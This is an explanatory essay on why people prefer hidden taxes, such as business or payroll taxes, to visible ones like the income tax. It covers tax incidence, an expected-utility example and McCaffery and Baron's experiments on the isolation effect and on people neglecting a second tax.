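# The isolation effect and the preference for hidden taxes: why people favour uncertain losses over certain, visible ones

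## Hidden taxes, uncertain losses and the expected-utility standard

A country of ten million households needs $10 billion a year to pay for health insurance. The government can add $1,000 to every household's income tax, or it can collect the same $10 billion from businesses. A business tax still comes out of somebody's pocket in the end. Owners may take lower profits, workers lower wages, or customers higher prices, and a given household cannot easily tell how much of this will land on it. People tend to like the business tax better all the same. In experiments on the web, McCaffery and Baron (2006), in *Isolation effects and the neglect of indirect effects of fiscal policies*, found that people prefer such "hidden" taxes to open ones, and more strongly when it is uncertain who will pay. (McCaffery works in law, Baron in psychology.)

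People have long suspected that taxpayers mind a tax less when they do not see it. Gamage and Shanske (2011), in *Three Essays On Tax Salience*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1848 that the money a taxpayer hands over directly is perhaps the only tax he is quite sure he pays. Mill thought that if all taxes were direct, people would notice taxation more and the government would have to be thriftier. The experiments are puzzling because people usually pay to avoid uncertain losses, which is why they buy insurance, yet here they seem to choose an uncertain loss over a certain one.

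### Who owes a tax and who bears it

The person who owes a tax to the government need not be the person it makes poorer. In their survey *Tax Incidence*, Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) call the legal duty to pay "statutory incidence" and the loss of welfare "economic incidence". "Incidence" alone usually means economic incidence. The legal duty and the loss can fall on different parties because people and firms respond to a tax by changing what they buy, hire and charge, which moves prices.

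Their example is the US payroll tax, which pays for Social Security and Medicare. By law employers and employees each owe half, but on the standard view employees bear all of it. Suppose an employer is willing to spend $53,000 a year in total on a worker. If the employer owes a $3,000 payroll tax, $50,000 remains for wages. If the worker owes the tax instead, the employer can offer $53,000, and the worker keeps $50,000 after paying it. How much of the tax each side bears depends on how strongly each responds to a change in the wage, or in economists' terms on the elasticity of supply relative to that of demand. Workers who would work nearly the same hours at a lower wage bear nearly the whole tax.

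A hidden tax is one that people bear without seeing it, usually because someone else hands over the money. A transparent tax is one that people see themselves paying, such as the personal income tax. *Thinking About Tax* (McCaffery and Baron, 2006) divides hidden taxes into two kinds. The employer's half of the payroll tax is *partially hidden* because workers don't see the money leave their pay, but anyone who looks into it can find out who bears the tax. The corporate income tax is *fully hidden* because even leading experts dispute who bears it. *The Political Psychology of Redistribution* (McCaffery and Baron, 2005) ranks that question among the hardest practical ones in public finance.

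So a worker who understands the payroll tax faces no uncertainty about it, because she is $3,000 poorer whether the bill is in her name or her employer's. She faces something like a gamble only if the tax is fully hidden.

Two taxes that raise the same sum can still cost people different amounts, because people who change their behaviour to avoid a tax lose something that the government does not collect. Economists call this the deadweight loss. Fullerton and Metcalf prefer to measure the full burden of a tax as the lump sum a person would give up to escape it, which normally exceeds what she pays. The example below ignores deadweight loss and assumes that each dollar of revenue costs households exactly one dollar.

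### What the classical rule recommends

Expected utility is the classical rule for choosing between uncertain options. Take each final outcome of an option, multiply its utility (a number for how much the chooser values it) by its probability, and add up the products. Then choose the option with the highest sum. For an option L that leads to wealth w₁ with probability p₁, wealth w₂ with probability p₂, and so on:

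EU(L) = p₁u(w₁) + p₂u(w₂) + …

The usual argument for the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if she were maximising a sum of this form. The philosopher Stefánsson lists five conditions in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. The person can compare any two options, and she ranks them without going in circles. She would accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in exchange for a likely improvement. When choosing between two options, she ignores any part they share. And she cares only about the final probabilities, not whether they come from one draw or several in a row. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman identified two further assumptions in the same foundations, dominance and invariance. Dominance rules out taking an option that is worse than another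 whatever happens, and invariance rules out changing a preference when only the description has changed.

None of these conditions determines the shape of the utility function u. Economists generally take it to be concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. In his example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it can be sensible for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000.

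A concave utility function implies risk aversion. If each additional dollar adds less utility than the last, a person with $49,000 gains less utility from winning $1,000 than they lose from losing $1,000. An even chance of either therefore has a lower expected utility than keeping the $49,000, although average wealth is the same.

Suppose a household has $50,000 in wealth and its utility is the natural logarithm of that wealth, a standard concave function. The income tax costs it $1,000 for certain. Under the business tax, it has a 50% chance of losing $2,000 and a 50% chance of losing nothing.

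| | Wealth if the business tax falls on the household (50%) | Wealth if it falls on others (50%) | Average wealth | Equivalent sure loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income tax | $49,000 | $49,000 | $49,000 | $1,000 |
| Business tax | $48,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 | about $1,010 |

The expected utility of the business tax is ½ ln 48,000 + ½ ln 50,000, or about 10.79937. The expected utility of the income tax is ln 49,000, or about 10.79958. A certain wealth of √(48,000 × 50,000), or about $48,990, has the same utility as the gamble, so the gamble is as bad as losing roughly $1,010 for certain. The household should slightly prefer the open income tax, which takes $1,000.

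The preference is slight, only ten dollars on a $1,000 tax, and other things easily outweigh it, above all the household's beliefs about its chances. If the household puts the probability of bearing the $2,000 at 49% instead of 50%, the business tax is already the better choice. At 40%, the business tax is only as bad as a sure loss of about $810. Preferring the business tax therefore doesn't by itself violate the expected-utility standard; we also need to know what odds the household had in mind.

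A more sharply curved utility function could make a stronger case for the open tax, but it would have strange results elsewhere. Stefánsson reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who, at every level of wealth, turn down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100. If they do so because their utility function is concave, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, no matter how large. To give sensible results for large stakes, a utility function therefore has to be nearly straight over small ones. Its curvature matters more when the stakes are large; for the same household, an even chance of losing $20,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about $11,270, well above the average loss of $10,000. But for an ordinary tax bill, the expected-utility rule implies that the household should be nearly indifferent between an open tax and an even-odds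 hidden one.

The 50% probability is a simplification. Economists call a situation risk when the chances are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity when they are not. Nobody can compute the chance that a corporate tax will fall on a particular household, so this is a case of ambiguity. A household can still apply the rule by using its best guess as the probability, but an explanation of its choice must then account for that guess too.

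### Three departures that are easy to confuse

Suppose the household does think the odds are even and still wants the business tax. It may prefer the uncertain loss to the certain one. It would then be risk seeking rather than risk averse, which violates none of the axioms. Stefánsson explains that a convex utility function, on which each further dollar is worth more than the last, can represent such a household. If utility is the square of wealth, for instance, the gamble is only as bad as a sure loss of about $990.

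A strong liking for the gamble is harder to reconcile with expected utility, for much the same reason that Rabin gave about strong aversion. If utility rises exponentially with wealth, just steeply enough for the household to treat the gamble as a sure loss of $800, the same household would value an even chance of winning or losing $10,000 at about $8,300. Hardly anyone would pay that for a coin toss with an average payoff of zero. This is only one functional form, but it suggests that the curvature of utility for wealth probably doesn't explain a strong preference for a hidden tax at even odds.

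It is more serious when a preference changes only because the description does. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) write that the rational theory assumes equivalent formulations of a problem lead to the same order of preference. Partially hidden taxes are a natural place to look for violations. The worker in the earlier example takes home $50,000 whether she or her employer owes the payroll tax. If she knows this and still prefers the employer's version, no utility function over final wealth, concave or convex, can explain her preference, because her final wealth is the same either way. If she does not know it, she has a false belief about the tax's effect on her, and her preference may follow sensibly from that belief. This makes it harder to interpret any experiment in which people change their minds after a researcher draws their attention to who bears a tax. They may have learned something new,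 or they may have been ignoring something they already knew, and only in the second case has their preference shifted with the presentation alone.

Inconsistency is harder to prove with a fully hidden tax. The income tax and the business tax in the table lead to different outcomes, so preferring one is not in itself inconsistent. To show inconsistency, a researcher needs to ask the same person a second question that presents the same facts differently. McCaffery and Baron design their studies this way. They look for people who contradict themselves, and they do not claim to know the right answer about taxes.

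Finally, a household might choose a dominated combination, a set of choices that leaves it poorer than another available set whatever happens. A single choice between the two taxes in the table cannot show this, because the business tax leaves the household richer if others bear it and the income tax leaves it richer if they do not. Showing it would require either a hidden tax that costs the household more in every case or several decisions whose results add up, as when people choose two taxes one at a time and end up with the worse pair.

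### Preferring a hidden tax and failing to react to one

Writers also use "hidden tax" in a sense that has little to do with preference. Gamage and Shanske distinguish *market salience*, how a tax's presentation affects what people buy and how much they work, from *political salience*, how it affects the way they vote. Salience here means how strongly something draws attention compared with the alternatives. They note that most authors call a tax hidden when voters discount it, but some use the word when shoppers discount it.

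The best-known evidence comes from *Salience and Taxation*, in which Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft studied a grocery store in Northern California that, like most American shops, added sales tax only at the till. When the store showed tax-inclusive prices on the shelf tags of some goods, customers bought significantly less of them. Shoppers who later answered a survey knew about the sales tax, but they had not taken it into account when choosing what to buy. The economists also found that alcohol buyers responded more to excise taxes, which are already in the shelf price, than to sales taxes.

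This is underreaction, in which people change their purchases or their work too little in response to a tax they do not notice. The grocery shoppers were not choosing between two taxes. A person can neglect a tax while shopping and still resent it as a voter, and some evidence suggests that people do roughly that. Gamage and Shanske cite work by Richard Ott and David Andrus, who found that car buyers do not fully account for the property tax on vehicles, while the people they questioned considered the same tax too high.

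People can also respond fully to a tax without recognising it as one. If a business tax raises the price of bread, a shopper sees the whole increase on the shelf and buys accordingly. She may still vote for the tax because, as far as she can tell, a business is paying it. Evidence that people underreact to a tax is therefore weak evidence about which tax they would choose.

Underreaction need not be a mistake either. The legal scholar Brian Galle observes in *Hidden Taxes* (2009) that existing models treat it as a calculated decision by taxpayers who find that working out the tax is more trouble than it is worth. Similarly, in Chetty, Looney and Kroft's model, people lose little by ignoring some taxes, although the effects on government revenue and social welfare can be large.

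There are three main explanations for the preference. McCaffery and Baron attribute it to an *isolation effect*. In their account, people judge a choice by the part in front of them, so they see that a business will pay without asking who ends up poorer. The second explanation draws on Kahneman and Tversky (1984). *Choices, Values, and Frames* described people as risk seeking when they face losses. On this account, a household that counts the $1,000 income tax as a sure loss would rather gamble on the business tax. The third is that the preference can be reasonable, because a household may have good reason to expect a business tax to fall mostly on other people.

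## The experiments on hidden and transparent taxes

All three explanations assume that people prefer hidden taxes, and much of the evidence for this comes from one series of web experiments. In the abstract of their 2006 paper, McCaffery and Baron report that people preferred hidden taxes, and did so more strongly when it was uncertain who would pay. People also minimised or ignored the indirect effects of tax policies, such as the price increases that follow a tax on business. When the researchers prompted them to think about indirect effects, the preference for hidden taxes weakened but did not go away.

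The abstract gives the direction of these results but not their size, and it does not describe how the researchers made it uncertain who would pay. They could have described one tax to everybody and varied only what people learned about who bears it, which would isolate the effect of uncertainty. Or they could have compared a fully hidden tax, such as a business tax, with a partially hidden one, such as the employer's payroll tax. Those two taxes also differ in what they tax and in whom people picture paying, so a stronger preference for the business tax might have nothing to do with uncertainty.

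McCaffery and Baron describe their methods more fully in two reviews of their work, *The Political Psychology of Redistribution* and *Thinking About Tax*. The reviews also describe the main experiment from the hidden-tax project, which was about insurance.

### Participants and method

McCaffery and Baron recruited participants through postings on websites and Usenet newsgroups (early internet discussion boards) and from earlier studies. In each study, about 50 to 200 people completed a questionnaire for $3 or $4 each. After an introduction, they saw 24 to 32 cases, one per screen, and had to answer each before moving on. The researchers usually excluded the 2–3% who went noticeably faster than everyone else. The participants roughly matched American adults in income, age and education, but most were women.

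McCaffery and Baron were looking for contradictions, so they used within-subject designs, in which the same person answers every version of a question. A few dozen paid volunteers would be a poor basis for estimating what share of Americans prefer a business tax, but it hardly matters whether someone is typical when the aim is to see if she contradicts herself. McCaffery and Baron also argue that the biases are probably widespread, because most of the contradictions run in the same direction and fit features of the US tax system.

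The approach works best when the two questions are equivalent. In another of their experiments, a married couple with one income of $25,000 pays $3,000 in tax, and an unmarried person with the same income pays that plus a $2,000 surcharge. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the unmarried person pays $5,000 and the couple gets a $2,000 bonus. Each household's tax is the same under both descriptions, yet people judged the bonus fairer than the surcharge. An income tax and a business tax are not equivalent, so people can prefer one without contradicting themselves. The insurance experiment therefore prompted people to think about each tax's effects, to see whether they changed their minds.

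### The insurance experiment

Participants considered four kinds of insurance, including health and life insurance, that either the government or private companies could provide. For each kind, they answered two types of question. The "Raise" questions asked how the government should collect the money, and compared an income tax with a payroll tax or a business tax. The "Pay" questions asked how the government should distribute the money, and compared tax deductions with tax credits or direct payments.

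A deduction reduces a person's taxable income, so its value depends on their tax rate. If a household can deduct a $1,000 insurance premium, it saves $300 at a tax rate of 30% and $100 at a rate of 10%. A household that owes no income tax saves nothing. A credit comes off the tax bill itself, so a $200 credit is worth the same to everyone who owes at least that much. When tax rates rise with income (a *progressive* tax), deductions therefore help the rich most. Government spending through deductions thus works against the shift of money from rich to poor that occurs when the government uses an income tax to raise revenue.

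McCaffery and Baron predicted that people would oppose the income tax until they thought about how it redistributes from rich to poor. They also expected people to favour the business tax until they considered that it might cost workers and customers money, as well as the people who own and run the business, and to favour deductions until they noticed who gains from them.

To test this, the researchers asked each question three times, once with a prompt. Everyone started with the same two unprompted screens, and the two groups then saw the prompts in different orders:

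| Screen | Question | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Raise | no prompt | no prompt |
| 2 | Pay | no prompt | no prompt |
| 3 | Raise | **prompt** | no prompt |
| 4 | Pay | no prompt | **prompt** |
| 5 | Raise | no prompt | **prompt** |
| 6 | Pay | **prompt** | no prompt |

Each participant saw 24 screens, six for each of the four kinds of insurance. The prompts were questions about how each option would affect incentives and the distribution of income, and an explanation of how deductions favour the rich. The researchers counted an answer as "favourable" if the participant chose the more redistributive method, which was the income tax on the Raise questions and a credit or direct payment on the Pay questions.

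People generally did not support raising the money through an income tax. This fits the first prediction and is the experiment's main evidence for a hidden-tax preference. The third prediction failed. People already preferred credits or direct payments to deductions before the prompt, and they abandoned deductions almost entirely after it. They thus favoured redistribution when the government was handing out money, but not when it was collecting it.

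In *Thinking About Tax*, McCaffery and Baron conclude that people's aversion to the income tax itself seems to outweigh their desire for redistribution. Two years earlier, in *Masking Redistribution (or its Absence)*, Baron and McCaffery (2004) had similarly summarised the then-unpublished work as showing that people would rather the government did not use an income tax either to raise money or to spend it.

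This differs somewhat from liking hidden taxes. Someone who dislikes seeing herself pay has a reason to oppose raising revenue through the income tax, but a deduction lowers her bill. If a single motive explains both sets of answers, it seems more likely to be hostility to the income tax than a reaction to visible costs.

Participants may have had more than one motive, though. Americans claim tax credits on their income tax returns too, so a person who prefers a credit to a deduction is not avoiding the income tax system. She may just think the credit is fairer, which would fit with most participants' support for redistribution. If so, the Pay answers are irrelevant, and we still need to explain why the same people rejected the more redistributive tax on the Raise questions. Hiddenness could be the reason, but the experiment doesn't rule out others.

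The Raise score also combines the payroll tax, which is only half hidden, with the business tax, which is fully hidden. American workers see their own half of the payroll tax on their payslips, but not their employer's half. The combined score therefore doesn't show how much people liked each tax. Neither review gives the number of people in this experiment, the percentage who preferred each tax, or a significance test. The results appear as lines on a chart, with the Raise answers at the bottom and the Pay answers at the top.

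### How much the prompts changed

Prompts made people's answers more redistributive in general, but in *The Political Psychology of Redistribution*, McCaffery and Baron call the effect "very slight". *Thinking About Tax* omits this remark, though it describes the experiment in nearly the same words, and the abstract of the 2006 paper reports only that prompting reduced the preference without eliminating it. These accounts are compatible, especially since the abstract covers several experiments and its statement may rest partly on the others, but they leave rather different impressions of how much prompting mattered. If people chose the business tax only because they had never asked who would end up paying, one would expect a reminder to change many minds.

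Part of the problem may be that the design was not very good at detecting a change. The cleanest comparison for the Raise questions is on screen 3, where Group 1 has just seen a prompt and Group 2 has not. By screen 5, Group 2 has been prompted too, but Group 1 has already thought about the effects of each tax and may still have them in mind. If so, the difference between the groups on screen 5 understates the effect of prompting.

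The comparison on screen 3 is also between different people, so it is less precise than a within-subject comparison. If 100 people in two equal groups each gave one yes-or-no answer, and opinion was about evenly split, the groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Using answers about four kinds of insurance and everyone's earlier unprompted answers would improve the precision, but a modest effect could still be hard to detect.

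The prompts also combined two messages. They encouraged people to think about who would bear a business tax, and they pointed out that the income tax is progressive while the other two are not. A participant who moved towards the income tax may have realised who would bear the hidden tax, or she may have always wanted the rich to pay more and only now learned which tax would do it. Only the first explanation would support the isolation effect. But the change was small, so this ambiguity is perhaps less important than the possibility that many participants didn't take in the prompts.

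A related experiment by Baron and McCaffery makes this plausible. They asked 104 people to rate ways of paying for ten goods and services on a nine-point scale, and then to rate them again after reading why deductions save more money for the rich. The second round included a test question about the explanation, which was on the same screen. Even so, 28% of the answers showed a misunderstanding, and 43% of participants made more than one error.

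Baron and McCaffery then looked only at answers from people who had understood and who thought the rich should pay more, because the explanation should have moved them. Before the explanation, these people rated deductions 0.26 points above the average of two alternatives that were more redistributive. Afterwards, they rated them 0.09 points below. The shift was statistically significant (t = −2.56 with 76 degrees of freedom, p = 0.013) and went the expected way for all ten items, but it was only about a third of a point on a nine-point scale. It was this small even though the fact being explained takes one line of arithmetic to check. Who bears a business tax is a much harder question, so a weak response to a short prompt is not good evidence that people had thought the matter through and still wanted the hidden tax.

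### Other differences between the taxes

An ideal test of whether visibility matters would compare two taxes that differ only in visibility. The income, payroll and business taxes differ in other ways too, most obviously in how they divide the burden between rich and poor. Gamage and Shanske define tax salience to exclude reactions to a shift in the burden from one group to another, so some of what the insurance experiment measured may not be a salience effect by their definition.

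This could bias the result either way. Most participants favoured redistribution, and the income tax was the more redistributive option. If they knew that, progressivity should have pushed them towards the income tax, which makes their preference for the alternatives more striking. But some people may well assume that wealthy owners bear a tax on business, and choose it because they want the rich to pay. They might be wrong about who bears the tax, but they would still have thought about it.

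People may also react to the taxes' different names. McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax*, tested the effect of the word "tax". They asked 106 people to rate ways of paying for 15 services on a seven-point scale from "awful" to "excellent". The items came in pairs with the same cost. In one version residents paid a tax and the government paid for the service, and in the other they paid the provider directly. Separate pairs covered a fixed charge, a charge based on ability to pay and a charge based on use.

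There was no general dislike of taxes. People rated the two versions equally in 52% of pairs, preferred the tax in 25% and preferred the direct payment in 22%. The service made a considerable difference:

| Service | Rating of the tax minus rating of the direct payment |
| --- | --- |
| Fire department | +0.72 |
| Education | +0.61 |
| Social security | +0.55 |
| Theft insurance | −0.66 |
| Telephone service | −1.15 |

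McCaffery and Baron point out that they cannot always tell whether people were responding to the word or expected the service itself to change with the method of payment. Even so, the experiment suggests that a dislike of the word "tax" probably does not explain the hidden-tax result. All three options for raising the money were called taxes anyway, so such a dislike would have counted against each of them. The experiment does not show whether the name "income tax" puts people off more than the other two names.

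Familiarity also seems to matter. People were more willing to pay for a service through a tax if taxes already funded it where they lived, and McCaffery and Baron wonder if "tax aversion" is really an aversion to *new* taxes. An American used to funding government insurance through the payroll tax might therefore prefer that tax to an income tax, even if the full amount of the payroll tax were visible to her.

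An average near zero can also hide groups with opposite reactions. In the same experiment, separate analyses of each person's responses found 12 people significantly against the tax versions and 14 significantly for them. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber asked 898 Americans to choose between products that were identical except that one included a surcharge for carbon emissions. Calling the surcharge a "tax" instead of an "offset" changed the preferences of Republicans and Independents, but not those of Democrats. If the name "income tax" has a similar effect, the mix of parties in a sample of 50 or 100 could affect how the income tax compares with the alternatives.

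A better test would hold the tax fixed and vary only how visible it is. A researcher could use the $3,000 payroll tax from the earlier example and vary whether the employer or the worker owes it. Both versions would have the same name, revenue and progressivity, and she would only need to check that people understood that their take-home pay was also the same.

### Hypothetical policies and missing replications

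Participants' answers in these experiments did not affect their taxes, so they had no financial reason to work out who would ultimately bear a business tax. They also had 24 or more screens to get through. Both factors could have made them neglect indirect effects more than they would with their own money at stake. But ordinary voters also have little incentive to study tax incidence, so the inattention may be realistic. Referendum experiments with real payments can help to settle this question.

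The real tax system also offers only limited evidence that voters prefer hidden taxes. McCaffery and Baron argue that hidden taxes are large and growing in the United States, as one would expect if voters like them. But governments have other reasons to tax businesses, and Galle writes in *Hidden Taxes* that there has never been convincing evidence that low salience leads to higher taxes. Gamage and Shanske likewise describe the findings on tax salience, in markets and in politics, as tentative.

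Baron lists the 2006 paper as one of his important papers, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the hidden-tax studies. This is probably the biggest gap in the evidence. The uncertain-payer result is the most important one to replicate, because it makes the preference puzzling and the abstract gives no figures for it.

Olsen, Kogler and colleagues (2019) studied a related question in *Are consumption taxes really disliked more than equivalent costs*. They closely repeated two experiments in which people had preferred a discount described as tax relief to an ordinary one. The experiments tested how people feel about taxes in general and did not compare a hidden tax with an open one.

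Davis (2006), in *Rebate subsidies, matching subsidies and isolation effects*, applied McCaffery and Baron's explanation to charitable giving. If a donor gives $10 and gets $5 back, she has spent $5 and the charity has $10. The result is the same if she gives $5 and a sponsor adds $5. Yet in experiments, charities receive more with matching than with equivalent rebates. Davis tested whether this happens because donors prefer matching or because of an isolation effect.

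## The view that people judge the tax in front of them and stop there

A choice between an income tax and a business tax is a gamble only for someone who wonders who will end up paying the business tax. McCaffery and Baron think a tax's effects are often fairly obvious to anyone who asks how a firm's managers would respond to it, but they suspect that many people never ask. A household that looks only at who hands over the money sees a $1,000 loss from the income tax and no loss from the business tax. It compares $49,000 with $50,000 and picks the business tax, whatever its attitude to risk.

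This view would solve the puzzle without an oddly shaped utility function. It would also explain why a worker might want her employer to owe the payroll tax, a choice that involves no gamble. She might be able to work out that her wage would fall, but not think of it when she chooses.

The name "isolation effect" comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who meant something narrower by it.

### The original isolation effect

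Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) describes the isolation effect as people's tendency to ignore whatever their options have in common. This makes people inconsistent when the same choice is presented in different forms. The two psychologists drew their evidence from hypothetical questions they asked students and university staff. The sums were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month.

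Problem 10 is a game with two stages. There is a 75% chance that the game ends at the first stage and the player wins nothing. Otherwise she reaches the second stage, where she can have either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. She must choose between these before the game starts. Of 141 people, 78% chose the certain 3,000.

The player has only a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, so she is in effect choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20). When Kahneman and Tversky offered people those odds in a single stage, 65% of 95 people preferred the chance of 4,000. Players of the two-stage game seem to have ignored the first stage, which was the same whatever they chose. Their answers resemble those to a third question, which had no first stage and in which 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.

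Expected-utility theory allows people to ignore something that both options share, and someone who obeyed the theory would give the same answer with or without the first stage. But people also give extra weight to certainty, and when they ignore the first stage, a 25% chance of 3,000 looks like a sure thing. So in this game isolation makes people inconsistent only in combination with another bias.

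Problems 11 and 12 begin with a bonus. People imagined that they had received a sum of money on top of whatever they owned, and then chose between a sure option and a risky one:

| | Bonus | Sure option | Risky option | Chose sure | Chose risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 11 (70 people) | 1,000 | gain 500 | 50% chance of gaining 1,000 | 84% | 16% |
| Problem 12 (68 people) | 2,000 | lose 500 | 50% chance of losing 1,000 | 31% | 69% |

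In both problems the sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer than before the bonus, and the risky option leaves her either 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability. The final outcomes match, yet most people took the sure option in one problem and the gamble in the other. They apparently set the bonus aside because it came with both options, and then saw only gains in Problem 11 and only losses in Problem 12. (The explanation of hidden taxes by risk seeking starts from the 69% who gambled.)

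### From shared parts to anything out of view

In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the isolation effect, people ignore exactly the parts that the options share. The income tax and the business tax both raise $10 billion and pay for the same health insurance, so ignoring those facts is harmless. But the lower wages and higher prices that follow a business tax come with only one of the options, so the original isolation effect is no reason to think that people will overlook them.

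McCaffery and Baron need a wider idea, which they draw from two other lines of research, one of them in the psychology of reasoning. Paolo Legrenzi, Vittorio Girotto and Philip Johnson-Laird argued in 1993 that people think with *mental models*, simple representations of a situation, and where possible use a single model containing only the information they have been given. They called the result a focusing effect. *Cultural Differences in Opportunity Cost Consideration* describes their decision experiment, in which people decided whether to do something in a foreign city, such as see a film or go to a sporting event. Participants who also read about other things to do there were more likely to ask about alternatives before deciding, while the others tended to consider little besides the activity they were deciding on.

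This view fits the business tax much better. The question mentions a business and a payment to the government, so a person's model contains only those two things, not shoppers or workers. In *Reasoning together*, Butera and Buchs call focusing an inevitable result of reasoning with very few models, but add that it can be inhibited.

But mentioning an alternative may not be what makes people consider it. *Rethinking the focusing effect in decision making* (Cherubini, Mazzocco and Rumiati, 2003) replicated the original experiment, then showed that a mention is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to focus on an alternative. The paper concluded that people can consider alternatives that seem relevant even if nobody has mentioned them. If that carries over to taxes, people who work for a taxed company should think about their wages without a reminder, and a reminder should have little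 effect on people who don't see its relevance to them.

The other line of research is about *choice bracketing*. In *Choice Bracketing* (1999), Read, Loewenstein and Rabin distinguish people who assess the consequences of many choices together (broad bracketing) from people who make each choice in isolation (narrow bracketing). Broad bracketing generally leads to better results, but people often fail to do it even when they could. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) reports an experiment that tested each participant separately. Most bracketed narrowly, though a notable minority bracketed broadly.

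Bracketing is a fairly exact idea, but it applies only when there are several choices to connect, as when a voter sets the income tax one year and the payroll tax the next without adding them up. A voter who forgets about prices when choosing between an income tax and a business tax is making only one choice, so bracketing doesn't describe that case.

McCaffery and Baron define the isolation effect broadly enough to cover all of these cases. In their definition, people respond to the most salient aspect of a problem and ignore or underuse relevant information that is not immediately in front of them. With a definition this broad, we no longer have a rule for what people leave out. Anyone can identify the shared stage in Problem 10 before seeing any answers, but with a tax, researchers may be tempted to look at the answers first and conclude that whatever people neglected must have been out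 of view.

### Splitting one tax into two

The best evidence for the wider effect comes from experiments in which people neglected a second tax. McCaffery and Baron (2002), in *The Humpty Dumpty Blues*, asked 46 people to design a fair tax system when part of it was already in place. Each of 32 screens gave the rates of either a payroll tax or an income tax at five incomes, from $20,000 to $320,000. On half the screens, people filled in the total tax they thought fair, and on the rest they filled in a fair level for the tax not shown. Half of the answers were in dollars and half in percentages.

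To make the connection clear, the instructions explained that all income came from salaries, that the total was the sum of the two taxes, and that the government could use the money from either tax for any purpose. People could enter negative amounts if they thought the existing tax was too high for some group. Someone with a settled view of a fair total should therefore have reached the same total every time.

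These are some of the answers in dollars, which McCaffery and Baron converted into percentages of income and averaged over the five incomes:

| Tax already in place | Fair total, when people set the total | Fair total, when people set the other tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No payroll tax | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| Payroll tax rising from 0 to 20% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| No income tax | 15.7% | 13.2% |
| Income tax rising from 0 to 32% | 16.0% | 24.1% |
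| Average of all eight cases | 15.3% | 19.1% |

People ended up with a higher total when they set only one of the taxes (t = 7.42 with 45 degrees of freedom). Answers in percentages showed a similar gap, 17.4% against 21.9%. But when the given tax was zero, so that there was nothing to overlook, the gap disappeared or even reversed slightly.

On average, participants took an existing tax into account, but not nearly enough. With no payroll tax, they wanted an average income tax of 14.6%. With a payroll tax that averaged 10%, they wanted an income tax of 11.1%, a reduction of only 3.5 percentage points. When they answered in dollars, they made up for between 29% and 47% of the existing tax across the six cases that had one. So the view that people judge the tax in front of them and stop there is a bit too strong, at least for the average participant.

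Anchoring could explain some of this, since the screens displayed the existing tax in red next to each blank and people's answers may have drifted towards it. But it can't easily explain all of it. With the 10% payroll tax, a consistent person would have wanted an income tax of about 5%. An anchor of 10% could have pulled her up to 10% at most, and the average answer was higher than that. Misreading may also have played a part, since ten of the 46 people did not respond differently to the two kinds of question, but leaving them out made essentially no difference to the results.

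Even showing people both taxes did not solve the problem. In a further experiment, 88 people saw an income tax and a payroll tax on a chart and adjusted how steeply the rate of one of them rose with income. Two of the starting points had the same combined rate, which rose by 15 percentage points with each doubling of income. When the whole rise came from the income tax, people who adjusted that tax reduced the combined rise to 10.7 points. When the income tax accounted for only 5 of the 15 points, they reduced the combined rise to 13.6. The overall system was the same, but the tax they controlled looked less steep in the second case, so they reduced it less.

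Splitting a tax can also change which system people prefer. McCaffery and Baron asked 54 people to compare the fairness of several proposals with a standard system, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The proposals included a flat income tax and a steeply graduated one that paid money to the poorest households. When people saw a single combined tax, they rated the steep proposal slightly above the flat one (−0.50 against −0.69). When they saw the income and payroll taxes separately, they rated the steep proposal below the flat one (−0.49 against −0.33). McCaffery and Baron think the payment to the poor looked unfair because people did not see it as an offset to the payroll tax. People also rated proposals a little fairer overall when the tax came in two parts, though this result was borderline (p = 0.052).

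Both taxes were on the screen, so nobody in these experiments was choosing a hidden tax. The experiments show only that people did not combine the two taxes properly. Still, if people allow too little for a tax printed beside the blank they are filling in, they are unlikely to allow fully for a price rise that nobody has mentioned.

### Cutting services without adjusting taxes

The split-tax results may just mean that people found the sums too hard. Baron and McCaffery addressed this more directly in a study of spending cuts by checking whether people knew the fact they were failing to use.

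In one experiment, 78 people imagined a government that spent the same amount on defence, health care, education, social security and everything else. If the government stopped providing health care, education or social security, each household had to spend $2,000 a year to replace it. Cutting defence cost households nothing. Each cut reduced taxes by 5% of income. For each of the 16 combinations of keeping or cutting the first four services, people chose the distribution of income tax they thought fairest from six that ranged from flat to steeply progressive.

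A $2,000 bill is 10% of a $20,000 income but only 1.5% of a $130,000 income. Someone who wanted to keep the overall burden as progressive as before would therefore have to make the income tax more progressive with each of these cuts. On average, people hardly did so:

| Household income | Tax with no cuts | Tax after three cuts | Tax plus replacement costs after three cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
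| $130,000 | 33.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| $50,000 | 22.5% | 7.5% | 19.5% |
| $20,000 | 11.4% | −3.9% | 26.1% |

The gap between the tax rates of the richest and poorest groups was 22.2 percentage points before the cuts and 22.8 after them. Adding the replacement costs more than doubles the poorest group's burden and makes it the heaviest of the three. Baron and McCaffery worked out these costs afterwards, and the participants did not see them in this form.

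Few people underestimated those costs. Every screen asked how much extra each household would have to pay, and 95% of participants gave the right answer or one that was too high. The most common mistake was to count defence as well. The results were much the same when Baron and McCaffery left out everyone who underestimated the costs. So people had the relevant number in mind just before they chose a tax, but mostly did not use it.

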